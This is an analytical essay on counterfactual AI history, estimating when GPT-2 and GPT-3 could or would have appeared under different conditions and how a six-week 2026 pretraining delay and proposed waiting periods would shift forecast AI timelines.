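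Knowing the transformer's design might not have been enough to train a language model earlier. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, an older method of adjusting parameters, when each adjustment drew on more than 128 passages. A very large computer needs large batches of passages, because otherwise most of its processors are idle. Other researchers have since used careful settings to get SGD to work almost as well as Adam, a newer method, but a team in 2005 would have had to find those settings on a machine that took months to complete each full training run.

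Training a model as good as GPT-2 takes far less computation with the methods of 2026. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, describes training a model that slightly exceeds GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The training took eight H100 chips about three hours and cost $73. If the chips ran at half their top speed, they performed 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, BlueGene/L could have done this in a week, and Japan's Earth Simulator, the world's fastest computer from 2002 to 2004, in eight weeks.

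By these estimates, one computer needs from a week to more than a century to produce a model like GPT-2, depending on what its programmers know. Anyone who says that GPT-2 was possible in 2005 assumes that someone could already have come up with ideas that date from 2017 or later.

### A reason to spend the money

The owners of both supercomputers had other priorities. The Department of Energy bought BlueGene/L and Purple mainly to check, without test explosions, that ageing nuclear weapons would still work. Oak Ridge introduced Titan with projects on magnetic materials, engine combustion, nuclear reactors and the climate. A language project would have had to displace this work for months. On BlueGene/L, it would have produced a program that wrote fluent passages but did little else reliably.

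Cost alone did not prevent earlier training. Gwern notes that even GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of government, military or scientific budgets. Some language researchers also worked near large computers. The second-fastest machine on TOP500's November 2005 list belonged to IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, where a team had developed Candide, a pioneering system that learned translation from Canadian parliamentary records. Running at a quarter of its Linpack speed, that computer would have taken about 17 months to train GPT-2. IBM had the researchers and very nearly the hardware, but it had no method that required 10^21 FLOP.

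### Hardware or knowledge

MIT FutureTech argues that hardware efficiency was the main limit for 70 years, and that ideas and data largely followed from it. Shannon was predicting English text from statistics in 1948. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early artificial neuron, in 1957 and was discussing deep networks by 1962. Researchers discovered versions of backpropagation, the procedure for training such networks, several times before it came into general use in the 1980s. In 1990 Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that slow computers kept neural networks small, much as Moravec later said of AI in general. On this view, faster machines would have produced impressive results sooner, and those results would have attracted researchers and money, and led to the remaining ideas. Digital text also depended on hardware, because millions of people needed cheap computers to write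 the web.

Dynomight accepts that cheaper computing mattered but thinks the deeper problem was that nobody knew what could be achieved with it. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood the physics and everyone understood what success would mean. In 2000, nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the results would be. Researchers could justify only small steps, and each had to succeed before they could justify the next.

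Dynomight's thought experiment imagines a civilisation that has rebuilt the technology of 2005 and remembers only that 10^21 FLOP and a lot of text are enough to make a useful language model. Dynomight expects that it would not wait for the computers of 2018. This is plausible, since a government that believed this could have funded years of failed attempts. But its researchers would already know which method to pursue, what to train it on, and how much computation to try before concluding that it had failed.

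In both accounts, results attract people and money, which lead to better results. The accounts differ on whether cheaper computers or a credible promise of success would have started this loop sooner.

The ENIAC calculation shows that hardware ruled out language models in the 1940s, which nobody disputes, but it can't settle the disagreement about the years after 2005. For those years, MIT FutureTech's best argument is that researchers could have run too few experiments to learn quickly, even if each one was feasible. BlueGene/L could have managed about two runs of GPT-2's size a year. By comparison, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

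Gundlach and colleagues, from the same MIT group, add that a method that works very well at large scale may look ordinary at small scale, so researchers with weak computers can overlook it. Their measurements make this less convincing for the transformer. At only 10^15 FLOP, a modern version needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. A good desktop computer of 2005 could have done that much arithmetic in a couple of weeks. The modern version includes improvements made after 2017, so the original design's lead would have been smaller, but someone who had thought of that design could probably have noticed that it worked.

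Google's experience also counts against a strong form of the hardware account. The company had enormous computing power and a trillion words of text by 2006, but its researchers didn't invent the transformer until 2017. If ideas followed quickly from hardware, the invention should have taken less than eleven years. Google's experience is also a problem for Dynomight's account, because the company already believed that bigger language models were worth paying for.

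Experiments could help settle some of the remaining disagreement. At 2026 prices, 10^21 FLOP costs about $1,000, so a researcher could affordably train an LSTM with GPT-2's compute, using only methods published by 2005, and compare its writing with GPT-2's. If it came close, the ideas of 2005 were good enough, and researchers lacked either cheap computing or the confidence to use the computers they had. If it fell as far short as Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest, even confident researchers could not have produced GPT-2 on BlueGene/L without a better design. By the same curves, training an LSTM to match GPT-2 would cost between $80,000 and $370,000, and would show whether the curves hold at that scale.

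No experiment of that kind can show how fast researchers would have found the transformer if they had been looking for it. Historians could learn more by examining how much computing power language researchers sought and used. Rejected requests for supercomputer time, or models that used all the computing power their designers could get, would support MIT FutureTech. Dynomight would have the better case if laboratories routinely left computers idle that could have trained larger neural networks, and their records showed that nobody thought it worth trying.

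## What if GPT-3 had not been built or published

Claims about what would have happened otherwise are easier to check for 2020 than for 2005, because several companies trained models like GPT-3 soon after it appeared and recorded when they did. Ben Cottier, who later led the study of training costs, collected those records in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

He estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than the field would have expected. People often confuse this with his separate estimate that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months.

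### When GPT-3 was due

For the first estimate, Cottier asked when an expert in early 2020 would have expected a model like GPT-3. He averaged three answers:

| Basis | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | 90% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | August 2021 to April 2023 | 30% |
| Trend, allowing for outliers | July 2020 | 2 | December 2019 to May 2021 | 50% |
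| One researcher's view | May 2021 | 12 | July 2020 to March 2022 | 20% |

The first estimate of when a similar model would have appeared without GPT-3 is the date when Epoch AI's trend lines reach GPT-3's training compute. Cottier thought this date was probably too late because the lines describe the average notable system, and GPT-3 was one of the most expensive.

For the second answer, he compared the compute used for individual language models with the trend for language models. Models with about ten times the trend's compute were common, so he took the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute as his answer. The third answer came from someone who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory and thought GPT-3 had led other laboratories to scale up about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

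The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months, which gives April 2021 when counted from May 2020. Cottier's 90% interval was 5 to 17 months. He also wrote it as October 2020 to October 2022, but 17 months after May 2020 is October 2021, so 2022 is probably a mistake.

Cottier's interval is too narrow. His three answers have margins of 3, 5 and 2 months, and combining them as independent measurements reproduces his range, with a margin of √(3² + 5² + 2²), or 6.2 months. But the first two answers use the same data and the same kind of trend, so an error in the trend would affect both. Cottier acknowledged this and said the interval should probably be wider. If all three errors moved together, it would run from 1 to 21 months.

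Even that range assumes the three answers measure the same thing. The first two are 23 months apart because one concerns a typical model and the other a record-breaking one. If the weights instead represent the chance that each method is correct, the 90% range runs from about six months before GPT-3's publication to 31 months after it.

The researcher's answer also fits poorly, because it describes GPT-3's influence on other laboratories rather than when anyone expected the model. Leaving it out barely changes the average, which becomes 10.6 months.

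The allowance for outliers matters more. In the trend Cottier used for language models, compute grew about 6.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase took about 15 months. Allowing outliers of only five times the trend would have moved the second answer from July to about December 2020, and allowing none would have moved it to late 2021.

A forecaster could also have started from Meena, a Google chatbot announced in January 2020 that used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. If compute grew 4.5 times a year, a model with GPT-3's compute would have followed in about October 2020. The same growth rate applied to GPT-2 gives late 2022. GPT-3 was therefore four months early if the forecaster treats Meena as its predecessor, or two and a half years early if the forecaster treats GPT-2 as its predecessor.

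Cottier thought the most likely reason for the early arrival was that OpenAI was willing to spend more on compute than its rivals, especially Google. His 11-month estimate is best read as a measure of how surprising GPT-3's timing was. It doesn't show how much later a similar model would have appeared without OpenAI, because the trend he compared GPT-3 with includes OpenAI's models.

### How quickly others caught up

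DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Meta was the first developer to copy GPT-3 deliberately and report success, 23 months after the paper, when it released OPT-175B in May 2022. Meta also let approved researchers download the model, which OpenAI had never done with GPT-3.

Copying was much cheaper than going first:

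| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

GPT-3's final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. The low end is close to the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser considered reasonable. Meta's chips had 2.5 times the top speed of OpenAI's at a similar rental price. By the developers' own reports, Meta used 47% of its chips' top speed and OpenAI used 21%. Together, these differences account for a factor of 5.6 out of the sevenfold saving.

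Cottier counted OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3, as equal to the original because its average score on 14 tests was only about 2% lower, the largest gap his definition allowed. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. By a stricter standard, then, a successful copy took longer than 23 months.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had also set out to copy GPT-3. The cloud company CoreWeave lent it chips for free, but EleutherAI's best model had only 20 billion parameters and performed significantly worse than GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was the cost of compute, and the second was engineering skill.

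For his second estimate, Cottier tried to separate what these developers would have done anyway from what they did because of GPT-3. He put the effect on DeepMind and Google at six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the people behind Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019. GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", Irving said. Google seems to have paid less attention. Cottier estimated that Google took 18 months to produce a model, PaLM, that surpassed GPT-3. He could not tell whether rivals had reacted to rumours, to the paper, or to the excitement a few weeks later when people posted GPT-3's writing online.

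Together, the two pieces of evidence give a rough estimate of when a comparable model would have appeared if OpenAI had never built GPT-3. If knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, Gopher would otherwise have been ready around June 2021, 13 months after GPT-3. Cottier's interval gives a range from January 2021 to June 2022. Another developer might have built a comparable model before DeepMind, which would have shortened the wait.

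This is close to the 11 months Cottier estimated from trends, but both ranges are so wide that the agreement only weakly supports either number.

If OpenAI had built GPT-3 and kept it secret, the model would have existed on the same date, but rivals would have been slower to build similar ones. Cottier thought that GPT-3 had finished training in October 2019 and that OpenAI had in fact held back the paper for about four months. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year after training it. Without GPT-3's publication, the public might therefore have waited until 2022 to learn that such models were possible, even if one had existed since 2021.

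### Whether OpenAI brought later models forward

A year's delay to GPT-3 would not necessarily have delayed every later model by a year. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on making language models follow human intentions, thought it plausible that something that makes AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would brings the overall timeline forward by about half a year. Excitement speeds things up, but it still takes time for chips to improve, investors to commit more money, new researchers to learn the field and companies to build products.

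Christiano was discussing AI in general, and his ratio was only an illustration. If it held for GPT-3's 11 months, later systems arrived five or six months early.

Christiano was responding to a more specific charge, that OpenAI's safety researchers had sped up AI. The dispute was over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had helped to develop. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly. OpenAI used this method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite.

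In January 2023 Christiano argued that the method had made little difference to how soon useful models arrived. He reasoned that a developer could get most of the benefit by training a model to imitate good answers written by people, and that as models became more valuable, companies would have had strong reasons to invent something similar anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of investment, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had nearly the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue. He thought it shocked people because they had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

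In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. A gain that large supports Habryka's view that the method mattered commercially. But in the same experiments, training by imitation alone produced a clear improvement, so a chatbot without human feedback would have been worse than ChatGPT, though still much easier to use than GPT-3.

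GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The money ChatGPT attracted can't have brought GPT-4's training forward, so ChatGPT had almost no effect on when machines reached an ordinary literate standard. It could have sped up GPT-4.5 and the other models that followed.

GPT-3 is more likely to have changed that date. GPT-4 needed far more compute, which OpenAI or Microsoft probably would not have paid for without GPT-3's success. Christiano's argument about imitation does not apply here because it concerns how developers tune a large model, not whether they decide to build one.

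### What researchers thought halved inputs would have done

In their surveys of AI researchers, Grace and her colleagues asked more broadly how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if there had been less of one input, such as hardware improvement, funding, research effort or training data.

For research effort, respondents imagined that there had been 500 researchers instead of 1,000. For hardware, they imagined that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. They then estimated what percentage of progress would not have happened.

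Respondents to the 2023 survey thought slower hardware improvement would have reduced progress the most, and that halving research effort would have had one of the smallest effects. This fits the economic models. GATE uses an exponent of 0.4 for research investment, so halving research effort would slow progress to 76% of its original speed.

The question's wording also favours hardware, though. If computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, a dollar buys a quarter as much computing at the end of the decade, while halving the funding leaves developers with half as much. If only training compute matters and it grows 4.5-fold a year, developers with a quarter of the compute would be 11 months behind, and those with half would be five and a half months behind. Hardware would look twice as important as funding only because the hardware scenario involves a larger cut in compute.

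The answers are also difficult to convert into dates. If AI progressed steadily over the decade, losing half the progress would leave the field five years behind. But a respondent who gave the same answer and thought that half the progress had come in the last two years would mean a delay of only two years. The surveys never defined a unit of progress, so the answers are more useful for ranking the inputs than for estimating how much later GPT-3 or GPT-4 would have come.

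### How to judge a counterfactual

Historians and political scientists have long argued about claims of this kind. In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later became known for his work on superforecasters, and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for them in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. A good counterfactual should:

- state exactly what changes and what follows
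- connect the two with assumptions that are compatible with each other and with the change
- alter as little of known history as possible
- agree with well-established theory
- agree with well-established statistics
- imply something that people can check elsewhere

Cottier clearly defines the result, including which models count as similar to GPT-3 and how close a copy must come. He is less clear about the hypothetical change, because an expert being surprised in May 2020 is different from OpenAI never having trained the model.

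The effect also depends on why GPT-3 wasn't built. If OpenAI had lacked money in 2019, its researchers would still have believed in scaling and would probably have trained GPT-3 when chips became cheaper. Very little else would have changed, and the delay would probably have been about a year. If OpenAI's leaders had never believed in scaling, there might have been no GPT-2 either. The trend that Cottier extrapolated would then have been lower, and Anthropic, which members of the GPT-3 team founded in 2021, might not exist. His 11-month estimate therefore can't apply to that case.

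The theoretical case that another developer could have matched GPT-3 is strong. Scaling laws imply that any competent developer with enough compute and text would have reached a similar loss. OpenAI had published its version of these laws in January 2020, so rivals did not need a secret method to repeat the result.

GPT-3 does not seem to have been a freak event. It used roughly 15 times as much compute as the trend for language models implied for its date, but Meena was about 11 times above the trend and a well-known translation model from 2014 about 18 times. This favours Cottier's estimate of two months over the 25 months he got from the average trend.

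Researchers could check Cottier's estimate of GPT-3's influence by measuring how quickly rivals matched other famous systems. Stable Diffusion, a freely available image generator, appeared about four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-3, on newer chips, which fits Cottier's view that cost controls how fast others can copy a system. One comparison is not enough to test a six-month effect, and Cottier called for more case studies.

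#### Independent discovery

The best evidence that an advance was coming anyway is that several people made it independently at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, including the calculus and the telephone. If two teams succeed within months of each other without contact, removing one of them would delay the advance by at most those months.

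Cottier found no model equal to GPT-3 that was developed independently of it. The nine comparable models he identified all came after OpenAI's paper, so their developers knew such a model could be built. But others were already working toward similar models before May 2020. Nvidia published an 8-billion-parameter model and its training code in September 2019, Google had Meena in January 2020, and DeepMind had started the work that led to Gopher. A delay of many years is therefore implausible, though this evidence doesn't show whether the delay would have been closer to six months or eighteen.

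Internal company records would be better evidence. For example, an early 2020 budget request at Google or DeepMind for a model of GPT-3's size would show that a rival had planned one without OpenAI's example.

#### Backtests

A counterfactual forecast can't itself be checked, but the method behind it can be run on earlier cases. Cottier's rule for outliers is to take the date when the trend reaches a tenth of a model's compute. He mentions three earlier models that stood far above the trend, and the rule can be applied to each:

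| Model | Date | Compute relative to trend | Arrived before the rule's date by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | September 2014 | 18× | 4 months |
| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 345× | 23 months |
| Meena | January 2020 | 11× | under 1 month |

Cottier excluded Google's system as too extreme to affect what people expected. That is reasonable for judging surprise, but a forecaster in 2016 would have been wrong about the system's date by almost two years, so Cottier's ten-month margin for this answer looks too small.

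Even this backtest is biased in the rule's favor, because Cottier read the trend from a 2022 chart that included GPT-3 and later models, data nobody had in early 2020. A fair version would use only models published by the end of 2019, and it would include all the record-breaking models of the period, not just the three he picked as examples.

### A six-week delay in 2026

How far a counterfactual moves a date depends heavily on exactly what changes, and a recent example shows this better than GPT-3 does. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining,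 the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks was mainly to improve security and alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a six-week delay in pretraining. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

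The main reason is that the company's other research continues while the training run waits. Researchers keep testing better algorithms and improving their data, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The new model appears later than planned but is better than one trained in November would have been.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), capability depends on effective compute, and software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. A delay that leaves software research running therefore interrupts only the smaller source of progress.

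The company does lose help from the new model. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and for six weeks Anthropic's researchers must use an older, weaker one. If this slowed research by 5 to 7% during the delay, the company would lose 2 to 3 days out of 42.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same effect for a possible limit on how well new models may predict text. If developers can't train better models but can keep improving their methods, they accumulate unused advances. Once the limit ends, they can catch up quickly and may return close to the original trend.

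Other changes have much larger effects in the group's models. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and committed Anthropic to a trial of 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how such waits would affect when superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) arrives. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

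| Assumed change | What it postpones | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
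| 15% cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waits have a bigger effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model, so each generation starts improving the next one later. Research still continues during the waits with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock note is only slightly behind. The cap has the largest effect because it slows the research itself.

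If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, a model with the same capabilities would have arrived when the next developer succeeded, however long OpenAI stayed out. Competition limits how much one company can delay a capability. If the leader is three months ahead, stopping it forever postpones the capability by three months, and delaying any other company does not postpone it at all. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

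The estimate of 2 to 3 days is only as reliable as the model behind it. The AI Futures Project says only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The group's December 2025 revision moved the median date for full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research.

An estimate of 2 to 3 days can be useful even when the forecast date is uncertain by years. The forecaster compares model runs with and without the delay, so many errors affect both runs equally and largely cancel. An error about how much progress depends on pretraining would not cancel. If new methods work only when developers can try them in full-sized training runs, pausing those runs would also slow the discovery of methods, and the true delay would be longer than estimated.

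It is also somewhat unclear what Anthropic changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have set it back even less. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which would slow research that the estimate assumes would continue as before.

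The delayed model's release will give outsiders some evidence. If its abilities match Anthropic's earlier trend for its release date, research probably made up for the lost weeks, as the AI Futures Project expects. If they are about six weeks behind the trend, the training run mattered more than the project assumes. Only unusually precise measurements could show a difference that small.
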